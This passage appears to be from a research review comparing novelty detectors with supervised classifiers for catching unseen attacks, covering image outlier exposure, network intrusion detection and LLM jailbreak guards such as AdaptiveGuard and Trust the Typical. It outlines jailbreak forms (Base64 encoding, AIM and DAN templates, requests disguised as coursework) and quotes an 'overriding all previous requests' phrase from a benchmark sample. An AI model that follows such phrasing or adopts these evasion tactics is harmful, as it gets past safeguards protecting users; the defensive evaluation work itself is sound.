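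By then, CSI had improved on earlier methods, and the ordinary classifier needed about 256 outliers to beat it on ImageNet. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, did better still with no further training. Given the name of the normal class, it compared how well each image matched "a photo of a [class]" and "a photo of something". Its training data probably included many pictures of the supposedly unseen classes, so these tests no longer provide much evidence about how to handle truly new inputs. Liznerski and colleagues, however, cite earlier work in which removing overlapping images hardly changed CLIP's average performance on other tasks.

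They also tested detectors trained with a single outlier. Using ten ImageNet classes, they searched for the outlier images that gave the best and worst results. The hypersphere classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.392 to 0.793, and the ordinary classifier's from 0.263 to 0.755. The hypersphere classifier, a one-class method, was less sensitive to the choice of outlier, but the worst one still left it performing worse than guessing. A developer could not expect to match the 0.793, because the search used the test results to choose the image. For the hypersphere classifier, training with the best single outlier worked about as well as training with 32 random ones.

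The hypersphere classifier lost its advantage as the number of outliers increased. The ordinary classifier overtook it with about 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and 32 on ImageNet, but it needed many outliers to compete on simple images such as handwritten digits.

Ruff and colleagues suspected that each photograph is so informative because it contains features at many scales, from fine texture to overall shape. To test this, they blurred the 64 outliers to remove fine detail. Even slight blurring quickly lowered detection performance on ImageNet. This supports their explanation, although blurring also makes it easy for the classifier to tell the outliers from the sharp normal images.

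### When outliers mislead

A small set of abnormal examples can also make a detector worse. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) compared detectors trained only on normal data with detectors also trained on one class of anomaly, at the same false-positive rate. On radio signals, the researchers added examples of one type of misuse that closely resembled normal signals. The detection rate rose from almost zero to over 93% for that type and a similar one, but fell by over 50% for two dissimilar types.

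The harm depended on how similar the added anomalies were to normal data. When tops were the normal class in a collection of clothing images, adding shirts as known anomalies improved detection of pullovers but made some dissimilar items harder to detect. Adding sneakers improved detection of sandals, boots and bags, and did little harm to detection of other items. Ye and colleagues suggest that training on anomalies that resemble normal data changes the detector's scoring more, which affects other anomalies unevenly. Training on both shirts and sneakers improved detection of most items but still worsened detection of trousers.

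*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) reports a similar effect with coloured digits. A classifier trained on a varied set of outliers had an AUROC of 0.98, and one trained on a narrow subset of the real anomalies, all blue, had 0.75. The second classifier was trained on more relevant examples, but it had probably learned to rely on the colour.

These results seem to conflict with those of Hendrycks and colleagues, who found that outliers closer to normal data often helped. The results probably differ because Ye and colleagues usually added one class of abnormal examples at a time, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used large, varied collections. A developer's collection of attacks may be more like a single class, because the attacks come from a few sources and use whatever techniques are popular at the time.

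Even a varied collection of outliers is of little use if it is unrelated to the anomalies a detector must find. Liznerski and colleagues used general photographs as outliers in a test on images of manufactured objects, where the anomalies were defects such as a damaged screw. The photographs contained no information about what these defects look like. The hypersphere classifier had an AUROC of about 0.70 and the ordinary classifier 0.66, compared with about 0.99 for a leading method designed for such images.

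Attacks on a chatbot are more like the damaged screw than the frogs and birds of the one-versus-rest tests. If airplanes are normal, a random photograph of a dog differs from them in many of the same ways as a test photograph of a frog. But someone who disguises a request for a poison as coursework tries to match the wording and tone of real students. Random web text is a poor substitute for such requests in training. Much of it isn't phrased as a request at all, so a detector could learn to separate it from normal prompts without learning anything about disguised harm. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed this problem in their text experiments and had to make the outliers more like the normal data to prevent it.

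Using real attacks as outliers avoids the shortcut but brings back the bias that Ye and colleagues found. The combined approach therefore needs abnormal examples that are varied and close to normal use, which are the hardest to collect.

### AdaptiveGuard

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses jailbreaks as outliers, then keeps training the detector on new jailbreaks that it flags. The researchers worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer service assistant runs on a language model. In a preliminary test, the guard model LlamaGuard-8B caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts, but only 12% when they were encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters, digits and symbols.

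AdaptiveGuard is a much smaller guard model based on GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. It learns to label prompts from 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe examples, all under 100 characters long. It treats both groups as familiar, so its reference data include harmful prompts, and a prompt counts as novel only if it differs from both groups.

For outliers, Yang and colleagues use 17,176 jailbreak prompts. These affect only a second loss, based on an energy score that is low when the model is confident:

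$$s(x)=-T\ln\sum_i e^{z_i/T}$$

$$L_{\text{OOD}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max(0,\,s(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-s(x'))^2\right]$$

The $z_i$ are the model's raw outputs for "safe" and "unsafe", and $T$ is a constant. With $T=1$, outputs of 5 and −5 give an energy of about −5, and outputs of 0 and 0 give about −0.7. The loss penalizes familiar prompts with energy above $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers with energy below $m_{\text{out}}$. This loss has the same weight in training as the ordinary classification loss.

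AdaptiveGuard detects novel prompts during deployment by measuring the Mahalanobis distance from each prompt's internal representation to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe one. It flags the prompt if the smaller distance exceeds the distances of 99% of the training prompts.

The researchers tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreaks, made by applying ten techniques to unsafe prompts, and 954 familiar prompts. They report a detection rate of 95.5% and a precision of 96.8%. These figures imply that the detector flagged about 3.5% of the familiar prompts, well above the 1% that the threshold allowed on the training data. If jailbreaks made up 1% of traffic and these rates held, only about 22% of flagged prompts would be jailbreaks.

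Some of the test attacks may also have been less novel than they appear. The outliers come from *JailBreakV* (2024), a collection that includes prompts built from 78 publicly available jailbreak templates. Two of the ten test techniques, AIM and DAN, are widely shared templates too. Yang and colleagues compared four ways of scoring novelty but did not compare training with and without outliers, so it is unclear how much the outliers contributed.

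After deployment, each flagged prompt triggers a small update to the guard model. To simulate this, the researchers took the 992 jailbreaks the detector had flagged, set aside 50 of each technique for testing, and trained on the rest one at a time. AdaptiveGuard typically reached its best detection rate on a technique after two updates, and LlamaGuard after four. AdaptiveGuard's F1 score on familiar prompts stayed at about 85%, compared with 80% for LlamaGuard-8B.

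In a more realistic test, a single copy of the model learned all ten techniques in turn and caught every held-out example. The researchers tested each technique after training on it, so the result does not show whether the model still caught the first technique after learning the tenth. The held-out examples also came only from jailbreaks the detector had already flagged.

All ten techniques disguise familiar kinds of harm, so only their form is new. The tests included no harmless prompts in the same forms, such as an innocent question in Zulu, so a model that learned to block everything in Zulu would have done just as well.

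False alarms are a greater danger for a system that learns from what it flags. The simulated updates used only real jailbreaks, but a deployed system would also flag harmless prompts. If it trained on those prompts as unsafe examples, it could learn to block legitimate requests. Sangfor's arrangement, in which staff review clusters of unfamiliar conversations, guards against this mistake but is slower to respond because staff have to wait for a cluster to form.

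## Which approach catches more new attacks at the same false-alarm rate?

Network traffic suits this comparison because public datasets sort attacks into families, so researchers can remove a whole family from training and test on it. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that machine learning rarely ran in real intrusion detection systems, despite its success at tasks like filtering spam, because it is better at finding things similar to what it has already seen than at finding new things. A spam filter trains on plenty of spam and ordinary mail, and most new spam resembles old spam, but a system that has to notice unprecedented attacks has examples of normal traffic and none of those attacks. Normal traffic is also more varied than people expect, so much of what looks unusual is harmless, and every false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

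Both strategies have a weakness. A classifier trained on known attacks relies on machine learning's strength at recognizing inputs similar to its training examples, but a new attack may not resemble the old ones. A novelty detector looks for new inputs directly, but it has to avoid flagging the many that are harmless. Researchers need to compare the two at the same false-positive rate to find out which does better, and many don't.

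### A comparison at unequal rates

In *Robust Anomaly Detection in Network Traffic*, Xu and Liu (2025) tested both approaches on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of about 2.8 million flows. A flow is a summary of one network connection, with features such as its duration and packet sizes. Xu and Liu kept three types of attack out of training. Two, slowloris and Slowhttptest, tie up a web server with very slow requests. The third, Bot, is traffic from infected computers under an attacker's control.

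Two neural networks, a multilayer perceptron and a convolutional network, were trained on normal traffic and the other 11 types of attack. Two novelty detectors, a one-class support vector machine and Local Outlier Factor, were trained only on normal traffic. Local Outlier Factor flags points whose surroundings are sparser than those of their neighbours. The test set contained 13,261 flows from the new attacks and the same number of harmless flows. The rates below are calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong decisions.

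| Detector | Attacks in training | New attacks caught | Harmless flows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 11 types | 17.5% | 0.25% |
| Convolutional network | 11 types | 19.5% | 1.9% |
| One-class support vector machine | None | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Local Outlier Factor | None | 38.0% | 16.3% |

Xu and Liu conclude that the one-class support vector machine is the most practical choice for real networks. It caught 65% of the new attacks, compared with 17.5% for the perceptron, but it also flagged 882 harmless flows, compared with the perceptron's 33. Much of this difference comes from the settings. They set $\nu$ to 0.05, which limits the share of training examples that fall outside the boundary to about 5%, so a false-positive rate near 5% was likely from the start.

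Half of the test flows were attacks, so the support vector machine's extra false alarms lowered its precision only to 91%, compared with 99% for the perceptron. If new attacks made up 1% of traffic, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 9% for the support vector machine and 42% for the perceptron.

These figures give only one point on each detector's ROC curve, so they don't show which would catch more new attacks at either detector's false-positive rate. If the perceptron's operators also flagged 6.4% of its remaining flows at random, its false-positive rate would match the support vector machine's, and it would catch about 23% of the new attacks. Lowering its threshold instead might catch many more, or fewer if the network gives some new attacks especially low scores. If operators discarded the support vector machine's alarms at random until its false-positive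 rate fell to the perceptron's 0.25%, it would catch about 2.4% of the new attacks, though raising its threshold instead might catch more.

Local Outlier Factor caught 5,043 of the 13,261 attacks, a recall of 38.0%, but the paper lists its recall as 83.7%, which would be the highest of the four detectors. The listed figure appears to be the share of harmless flows that it correctly passed (11,100 of 13,261). The paper's detection rates for each attack type confirm the lower figure, at 31.8% for slowloris, 41.5% for Slowhttptest and 46.8% for Bot. The other three detectors' recall figures are for attacks, as they should be.

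The choice of new attacks matters as much as the threshold. A detector trained only on normal traffic has no attacks in its training data, so all 14 types in the dataset are equally new to it. The one-class support vector machine caught 94.8% of Slowhttptest flows, but only 1.0% of port scans, 1.3% of attempts to guess file-transfer passwords and 0.1% of attempts to guess remote-login passwords. It flagged harmless flows several times as often as it flagged any of those last three types. If Xu and Liu had held out those three instead, the support vector machine would have caught about 1% of the new attacks.

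### Held-out families at a fixed rate

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) avoids most of these problems. It uses a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and removes duplicate flows, leaving about 1.7 million. It holds out each of six attack families in turn, retrains every detector on the other five, and repeats everything with five random seeds. It sets each detector's threshold so that only 1% of a separate set of harmless flows score above it.

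Four of the detectors were trained on labelled attacks: Random Forest, XGBoost, a convolutional neural network and a transformer designed for tables of data. Random Forest averages the votes of many decision trees, while XGBoost builds its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Two more detectors, an autoencoder and Isolation Forest, were trained only on harmless flows. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and treats points as abnormal if a few splits can separate them from the rest.

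Zaro first tested whether altered versions of known attacks could escape the supervised detectors. The simulated attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, mostly those that depend on what its own computer sends and when, and could roughly double the value of a typical one. Zaro used several methods to search for the most damaging changes. Under the most effective method, the detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of the altered attacks. They caught a smaller share of attacks from entirely new families, as the next table shows.

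| Held-out family (% caught) | Random Forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer | Isolation Forest (normal only) | Autoencoder (normal only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Distributed denial of service | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Port scans | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
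| Botnet | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Web attacks | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 | 10.5 | 4.6 |

On average, every detector trained on attacks caught more new attacks than either detector that was not. In a sample of 10,000 flows, 100 of them from a new attack, each detector would raise about 99 false alarms. At their average detection rates, Random Forest would catch 76 of the attack flows and the autoencoder about 5.

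The supervised detectors' averages depend heavily on which attack families resemble each other. All four detectors caught every flow from distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers flood a target at once, probably because they had trained on ordinary denial-of-service attacks. But when the neural networks trained on the distributed attacks, they caught only about 4% of the ordinary ones. The ordinary family includes several tools, some fast and some slow, so training on the narrower distributed family may not have prepared the networks for it.

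Port scans were the only large attack family on which a detector trained on normal data did best. Without them, Isolation Forest's average detection rate would be 0.4%, less than half the rate at which it flagged harmless traffic. By contrast, Xu and Liu's support vector machine caught only 1% of port scans, at a much higher false-positive rate. The two results come from different detectors and different versions of the data. The original collection has 158,930 port-scan flows, while Zaro's cleaned version has 7,695. Neither result is enough to say whether port scans generally look abnormal.

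Results also varied with the random seed. Random Forest caught 81% to 85% of port scans with two of the five seeds and 23% to 26% with the other three. The transformer caught 88.2% of botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. A developer who trained and tested a detector only once could easily be misled about how it handles new attacks. Only 221 botnet flows and 32 web-attack flows were available for each test, so Zaro draws no conclusions about those two families. Leaving them out barely changes Random Forest's average and raises XGBoost's to 53.0%.

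Zaro also tested a simple way for the tree-based classifiers to flag unfamiliar traffic. Each classified attacks by family and raised an alarm if it either predicted an attack or had low confidence that a flow was harmless. At the same 1% false-positive rate, this raised XGBoost's average detection of held-out families from 40.2% to 52.7% but lowered Random Forest's from 76.2% to 67.0%.

### Why a high AUROC can hide missed attacks

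The detectors trained on harmless traffic look much better by AUROC than by the share of attacks they caught. Isolation Forest averaged an AUROC of 0.88 but caught only 10.5% of the attacks, and the autoencoder averaged 0.90 but caught only 4.6%. On web attacks, the autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.951 but caught none of them.

Zaro attributes this to the long tail of odd but harmless traffic. To catch an attack at a 1% false-positive rate, a detector must rank it above 99% of harmless flows. Suppose that of 1,000 harmless flows, 900 are routine and score below 1, while 100 are odd, such as a monthly backup, and score above 5. Every flow from a new attack scores 3. An attack flow outranks 900 of the 1,000 harmless ones, so the AUROC is 0.90. But a 1% false-positive rate allows only 10 false alarms, so the threshold must be above 5 and the detector catches no attacks. It catches none until the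 allowed false-positive rate reaches 10%, when it can catch all of them.

AUROC can be so forgiving because it averages the detection rate over every possible false-positive rate. If $D(F)$ is the detection rate at a false-positive rate of $F$, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\int_0^1 D(F)\,dF\ \le\ 0.01\,D(0.01)+0.99$$

The inequality holds because the detection rate never falls as the threshold becomes more lenient. A detector that catches nothing at a 1% false-positive rate can therefore have an AUROC of up to 0.99.

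Supervised detectors have the same problem to a lesser degree. Random Forest and XGBoost had almost equal average AUROCs on held-out families (0.963 and 0.966), but Random Forest caught nearly twice as many attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Classifiers do have an advantage over novelty detectors on rare, harmless events. If a monthly backup is labeled "harmless" in the training data, training lowers its score unless it closely resembles a known attack. A novelty detector scores events by rarity, so the backup can still score high even if the detector trained on it.

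The long tail may also explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Xu and Liu's support vector machine flagged 6.7% of harmless flows, which may have been enough to also catch some attacks that looked less unusual than many harmless flows. Zaro's detectors could flag at most 1%. Even that rate is high, since a network with a million harmless flows a day would produce 10,000 false alarms.

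### Results that favour normal data

Novelty detectors do better in other experiments. *Jev-IDS* (Severo, Quincozes and Dias, 2026) compared an Isolation Forest trained on normal traffic with a Random Forest trained on labelled attacks. It used NSL-KDD, an old but popular dataset whose test set includes types of attack absent from its training set. In a sample of 874 harmless flows and 300 from new attacks, the Isolation Forest caught 57.3% of the new attacks and the Random Forest caught 26.3%.

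The researchers did not fix the false-positive rate, but the published precision and recall imply that the two rates were close. The Isolation Forest raised about 19 false alarms, or 2.1% of harmless flows, and the Random Forest about 21, or 2.4%. A higher false-alarm rate therefore can't explain why the Isolation Forest caught more new attacks. The classifier that Lau and colleagues trained without random examples had a similar weakness on the same dataset.

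Comparing detection rates can easily mislead if the methods aren't held to the same false-alarm rate. In the same experiment, a Random Forest trained on five labelled flows, one from each category of traffic, caught every new attack but also flagged about 764 of the 874 harmless flows.

It is unclear why training only on normal data did so much better on NSL-KDD. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) reports that the dataset's traffic is synthetic. Its normal traffic may therefore include fewer harmless oddities that score as high as attacks. Severo and colleagues treat the dataset as a way to compare methods, not as a model of current networks.

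Methods that learn without labels also did better in a much larger comparison. Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) tested 47 algorithms on 11 attack datasets and simulated unknown attacks in *Which algorithm can detect unknown attacks?*. Ensembles of several unsupervised detectors were better at catching the unknown attacks. However, the researchers chose each algorithm's settings for overall accuracy and did not match false-positive rates, so some of the advantage may come from raising alarms more readily. Learning without labels also differs from learning only from normal data, because unlabelled traffic can contain attacks.

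Zaro's two novelty detectors were simple, and stronger ones exist. In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors trained on harmless traffic, using Lycos2017, another version of the CIC-IDS2017 traffic. One of them, a modified autoencoder called DAE-LR, could catch 95% of distributed denial-of-service flows at a false-positive rate of 0.4%. Zaro's autoencoder caught 0.6% of flows of this type at a false-positive rate of 1%. But DAE-LR had to flag 80% of harmless traffic to catch 95% of attempts to guess passwords on websites. Its results may also be slightly inflated, because Wilkie and colleagues chose every detector's settings by AUROC, which requires examples of attacks as well as normal data.

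The experiment held out two attacks entirely. Heartbleed exploits a bug that lets an attacker read a server's memory, and SQL injection inserts database commands into a web form. The next table gives the AUROC for each.

| Detector | Training data | Heartbleed (AUROC) | SQL injection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | Harmless traffic and known attacks | 0.072 | 0.996 |
| Autoencoder | Harmless traffic | 0.995 | 0.686 |
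| CLAD | Harmless traffic and known attacks | 0.996 | 0.998 |

Whether the perceptron or the autoencoder catches more depends on the attack. SQL injection probably resembles the other web attacks in the perceptron's training data. Heartbleed resembles nothing in that data, and the perceptron scored it as less likely to be an attack than about 93% of harmless flows.

CLAD, proposed by Wilkie and colleagues, is a version of the combined approach. It trains a network to gather harmless flows around one point on a sphere and push known attacks towards the opposite side, without grouping the attacks with one another. In use, detection depends only on how far a flow lies from the harmless centre, so an attack of any kind can trigger an alarm. At the threshold that catches 95% of each held-out attack, CLAD flagged 0.7% of harmless flows for Heartbleed, while the autoencoder flagged 2.3%. For SQL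 injection, CLAD flagged 0.3% and the autoencoder flagged 34.7%.

These are the best results in the experiments, but they come from very little data. The original CIC-IDS2017 collection has 11 Heartbleed flows and 21 SQL injection flows, so a single flow can noticeably change the detection rate. Wilkie and colleagues averaged over 20 training runs, which averages out randomness in training but does not add any attacks.

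### How well a held-out family represents a new attack

Researchers often call these "zero-day" tests, after attacks that exploit a weakness before defenders know of it. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) objects that a new weakness need not produce new behaviour on the network. An intruder might use an unknown bug to log in and then copy files like any employee, so the traffic could look normal to both kinds of detector. Another intruder might use such a bug to launch an ordinary flood of requests, which a classifier trained on old floods would recognize. Holding out an attack family tests detection of unfamiliar behaviour, but real new attacks may be more or less unfamiliar than the held-out ones.

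A detector trained on labelled attacks can catch one new kind of attack and miss another. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022), a study of industrial control systems, tested three published detectors of this type, removing one category of attack from the training data at a time. In its gas pipeline experiment, a Random Forest's detection rate for commands that change the pipeline's settings fell from 97.8% to 2.2% when training left them out. Its detection rate for commands that misuse the control protocol stayed at 100% when those were left out instead. Precision hardly changed, so a sudden change in false alarms doesn't explain the difference.

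Removing a single type of attack from training usually hurt detection less than removing its whole category, but there were exceptions. Three of the attacks sent random false pressure readings, and the dataset's description did not distinguish between them. The detectors recognized two of these without training on them, because those attacks sent impossible values, such as zero or $6.9\times10^{31}$. The third sent believable values, such as 7.52, and detection dropped sharply when it was left out of training. A detector trained only on normal readings might also have missed it, since each value was normal on its own.

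Splitting the data randomly can also inflate results, because one attack campaign may generate thousands of nearly identical flows, some of which end up in training and others in the test set. Campos finds that published detection rates on these datasets are often too high for this reason, and recommends holding out whole campaigns. Holding out an attack family keeps its flows out of training, but similar harmless flows can still appear in both sets, so the measured false-positive rate may be too low.

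Zaro checked this by training on the earliest 70% of the traffic in each family and testing on the rest. False-positive rates rose from 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. Average detection of held-out families fell to 69.6% for Random Forest, 37.2% for XGBoost and 18.2% for the convolutional network, but the order of the detectors stayed the same. On a second dataset, recorded separately, the averages were higher, at 83.3%, 71.0% and 28.5%, although port scans and web attacks remained difficult to detect. Zaro did not report results for the normal-only detectors on this dataset, so their poor results at a fixed 1% false-positive rate come from a single dataset.

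Xu and Liu, Zaro, and Wilkie and colleagues all used versions of that dataset, which come from the same five days of recorded traffic, so their results are less independent than three separate papers would suggest. Campos found that classifiers trained on one dataset transfer poorly even to a closely related one. Random Forest's average of 76.2% is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on any particular company's network.

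### The missing comparison with adversarial training

Every supervised detector in these experiments trained on a fixed collection of labelled attacks, so none underwent adversarial training in the narrow sense. Zaro's searches only tested the finished detectors. No published study appears to compare adversarial training in this sense with a one-class detector on the same unseen attacks at the same false-positive rate. ImageNet-UA tested adversarially trained classifiers but no novelty detectors.

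Zaro calls the effect of adversarial training on held-out families an open question, and the study's own design would be well suited to testing it. A researcher could train the convolutional network once with ordinary training and once with adversarial training, which searches for damaging changes to known attacks. Both versions could then be compared with several one-class detectors on the same held-out families, with every threshold set on the same harmless flows. The convolutional network would be a good subject because its detection of altered attacks fell to 18.7% when Zaro allowed larger changes, up to about five times the original value for a typical feature, which leaves room to improve.

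Results from tree-based detectors give some reason to expect little benefit from adversarial training on new attacks. Zaro used an exact solver on up to 200 flows per family and seed to determine whether any permitted change could hide an attack. With changes that roughly double a typical feature, the solver certified that at least 99.8% of the flows would still trigger an alarm in Random Forest, and 100% in XGBoost, to the nearest tenth of a per cent. Adversarial training against those changes would therefore have almost nothing to fix, but Random Forest still missed an average of 24% of flows from held-out families, and XGBoost missed 60%.

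Resistance to altered attacks was also a poor predictor of which detector would do best on new ones. Random Forest and XGBoost were equally robust, but one caught nearly twice as many new attacks as the other. The transformer was more robust than the convolutional network but slightly worse on new families. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.60, which could easily occur by chance with only four detectors.

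Mixtures of known attacks were also easier to catch than new families. Zaro averaged the features of flows from two different families, and the detectors caught between 70.6% and 94.8% of these mixtures. Training on them would again prepare a model for inputs that the detectors mostly catch already. This is weak evidence against the idea that new jailbreaks recombine old ones, because averaging two rows of numbers is very different from combining two ways of disguising a request.

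Adversarial training could still help in a way these figures don't measure. It changes how a model responds outside the permitted set as well as inside it, and in ImageNet-UA, training on small pixel changes also improved accuracy under some very different distortions. A network trained this way might learn to rely on features that several families of attack share, but it might also learn to ignore features that would have helped it detect a new family.

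## Is an unusual input a harmful one?

Many chatbot prompts are unusual but harmless, just as a monthly backup is on a company's network. *JavelinGuard* (2025), a paper on small security classifiers for language models, reproduces one from WildGuardTest, a public collection of test prompts. The writer wants help translating a historical novel for a class assignment. He or she asks the model to imagine being a renowned linguist at a conference, and ends by telling it to treat these instructions as its default mode, "overriding all previous requests". WildGuardTest labels the prompt a jailbreak, although the request is harmless.

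A novelty detector might well flag it too. Whether an input is unusual and whether it is harmful are separate matters, which gives four cases:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | A student asks how a catalyst works. The detector correctly accepts the question. | A would-be poisoner asks a question worded like a student's. The detector misses it. |
| Unusual | A student wraps a translation question in elaborate role-play. The detector raises a false alarm. | Someone asks for malware in Base64. The detector correctly flags the request. |

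A detector that flags unusual prompts will miss harmful prompts that look normal and flag harmless ones that are unusual. Measuring unusualness more accurately doesn't fix either error. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, 80 of those 100 are unusual, and 2% of the harmless prompts are unusual too. Even a perfect detector of unusual prompts would miss 20 harmful prompts and raise 1,998 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct.

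The approach therefore depends on how much unusual inputs and harmful inputs overlap. Ganguly and colleagues write that adversarial prompts "must deviate from the statistical regularities" of ordinary language to work. This is plausible for jailbreaks, because a model trained to refuse plain harmful requests forces attackers to write strange ones. It is less plausible for harms that the model doesn't refuse, since people can request those in ordinary language. Tint's *PROOD* reports that existing novelty detectors often struggle with harmful prompts that look benign, and proposes examining the model's response together with the prompt.

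### Results on toxic posts

Ganguly and colleagues tested their detector, Trust the Typical, on 18 benchmarks. They compared it with other systems, including the guard models DuoGuard and PolyGuard and two commercial filters, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective, which scores the toxicity of online comments. In most of the tests, the harmful examples came from the benchmark, and the safe ones were held-out instructions of the same kind as those used to fit the detector.

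The paper defines its main measure, FPR@95, as a false-positive rate in the usual sense, but the published figures appear to be calculated from the harmful prompts rather than the safe ones. On OR-Bench, a test with 600 harmful and 1,500 safe prompts, the detector's FPR@95 is 22.17%. That matches 133 of the 600 harmful prompts, but no whole number of safe prompts gives that percentage. Several weaker detectors in the same test have an F1 score of 0.8333, which is what a detector would get by accepting every prompt if safe prompts counted as the positives.

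The figures are therefore probably the share of harmful prompts the detector misses when it flags 5% of safe ones. Lower is still better, and comparisons between detectors still hold, but the expected performance on live traffic changes. If 1% of prompts were harmful, removing recall and coverage from the detector would reduce the share of alarms that are correct from about 17% to 14%. Under the paper's own definition, the drop would be from 38% to 4%.

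The table gives FPR@95 on six benchmarks of toxic or hateful text for the version of Trust the Typical that uses a one-class support vector machine.

| Benchmark (FPR@95, %) | Trust the Typical | Perspective | PolyGuard | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 2.0 | 51.7 | 53.2 | 75.2 |
| Davidson | 3.5 | 10.7 | 22.2 | 61.7 |
| HatEval | 4.1 | 40.7 | 25.9 | 81.2 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16.7 | 51.1 | 53.8 | 91.1 |
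| Civil Comments | 17.2 | 14.1 | 54.5 | 67.4 |
| HASOC | 18.6 | 40.6 | 52.1 | 82.3 |

Trust the Typical did best on five of the six benchmarks, often by a wide margin, and Perspective did best on Civil Comments. But the paper's introduction exaggerates the margin by comparing its FPR@95 of 2.0% on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson with 75.2% and 61.7% for "the best baseline". Those two figures are for DuoGuard, which had the highest AUROC of the guard models on both benchmarks. That may be why Ganguly and colleagues chose it, but Perspective had a higher AUROC still and a much lower FPR@95. Compared with Perspective, the improvement is about 26-fold instead of 37-fold on OffensEval, and about threefold instead of nearly eighteenfold on Davidson.

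The scoring also made some guard models look worse than they are. Llama Guard normally answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the researchers converted these answers into a few fixed scores. With so few scores, the only threshold that meets the 95% requirement may classify every prompt the same way, which gives an FPR@95 of 100% regardless of how well the model distinguishes harmful prompts from safe ones. Scoring Llama Guard 3-1B by the probabilities of its answers instead lowered its FPR@95 on Davidson from 100% to 65.7%.

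The detector's results depend heavily on its encoders. With a larger embedding model of 4 billion parameters, its FPR@95 on OffensEval was 31.4% with a Gaussian mixture and 41.1% with a one-class support vector machine. On Davidson, the figures were 17.8% and 22.7%, both worse than Perspective's. Ganguly and colleagues ran this test to check that weak embeddings had not held back the other novelty detectors, and Trust the Typical still did much better than those. But a developer who chose the larger encoder for better protection would have lost most of the detector's advantage over Perspective on OffensEval and all of it on Davidson.

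### Results on harmful requests

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime usually writes an instruction, much like the ones in the detector's safe examples. On six collections of such requests, Trust the Typical did much worse. The next table compares the better of Trust the Typical's two versions with the best guard model on each measure.

| Benchmark | Trust the Typical (AUROC) | Best guard model (AUROC) | Trust the Typical (FPR@95, %) | Best guard model (FPR@95, %) |
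|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.889 | 15.8 | 66.5 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 0.790 | 45.4 | 66.9 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 | 0.872 | 59.0 | 78.0 |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 0.889 | 58.5 | 36.0 |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.853 | 78.5 | 72.7 |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.842 | 81.4 | 78.1 |

Trust the Typical led on both measures for AdvBench and JailbreakBench and trailed on both for HarmBench, BeaverTails and XSTest. Its other version had an AUROC of only 0.58 on XSTest, compared with 0.84 for DuoGuard. The paper calls PolyGuard the strongest rival and reports that it wrongly flags more than 64% of safe prompts on every benchmark. But Llama Guard 3-1B, when scored by its probabilities, had a lower FPR@95 on HarmBench than Trust the Typical, at 36.0% compared with 58.5%.

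No method in the table is good enough to rely on alone. If FPR@95 measures missed attacks, Trust the Typical would miss about four in five harmful XSTest prompts while flagging 5% of safe ones, and the best guard model would do only slightly better.

A simpler novelty detector, which scores each prompt by its distance from the nearest safe examples, also did better on posts than on requests. Its AUROC was 0.77 to 0.84 on the six toxicity benchmarks and 0.22 to 0.67 on the six collections of requests.

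AdvBench is the main exception, because its prompts are instructions and Trust the Typical still detected them well. The simpler detector had an AUROC of 0.42 on AdvBench, so it ranked these prompts as more normal than safe ones slightly more often than not. AdvBench requests closely resemble one another, so the recall and coverage features may explain much of the difference. If so, Trust the Typical would do worse on a single AdvBench request among ordinary traffic.

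### Harmless prompts that look risky

OR-Bench collects harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse because they sound dangerous, along with some toxic ones. Llama Guard 3-1B did best, with an FPR@95 of 14.8%, or 89 of the 600 toxic prompts. Trust the Typical had 22.2% (133 prompts) with a Gaussian mixture and 25.2% with a one-class support vector machine. DuoGuard had 43.5% and PolyGuard 53.2%.

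Ganguly and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard did so well because it had overfitted to this dataset. Their own detector had a more obvious advantage, because for this test they fitted it to 3,500 of OR-Bench's harmless prompts instead of the 40,000 general instructions. The result therefore doesn't show how often the general version would flag harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

It does address a different worry, that adding risky-sounding prompts to the normal data might make the detector accept toxic ones as well. The detector's AUROC still reached 0.934, slightly above DuoGuard's 0.931, so the encoders must represent some difference between the two groups. The researchers tried to make that difference clearer by having another language model write a safety analysis, which they placed before each prompt, but FPR@95 worsened from 22.2% to 32.7% with the Gaussian mixture. They suspect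 that the analysis moved borderline harmless prompts closer to the harmful ones.

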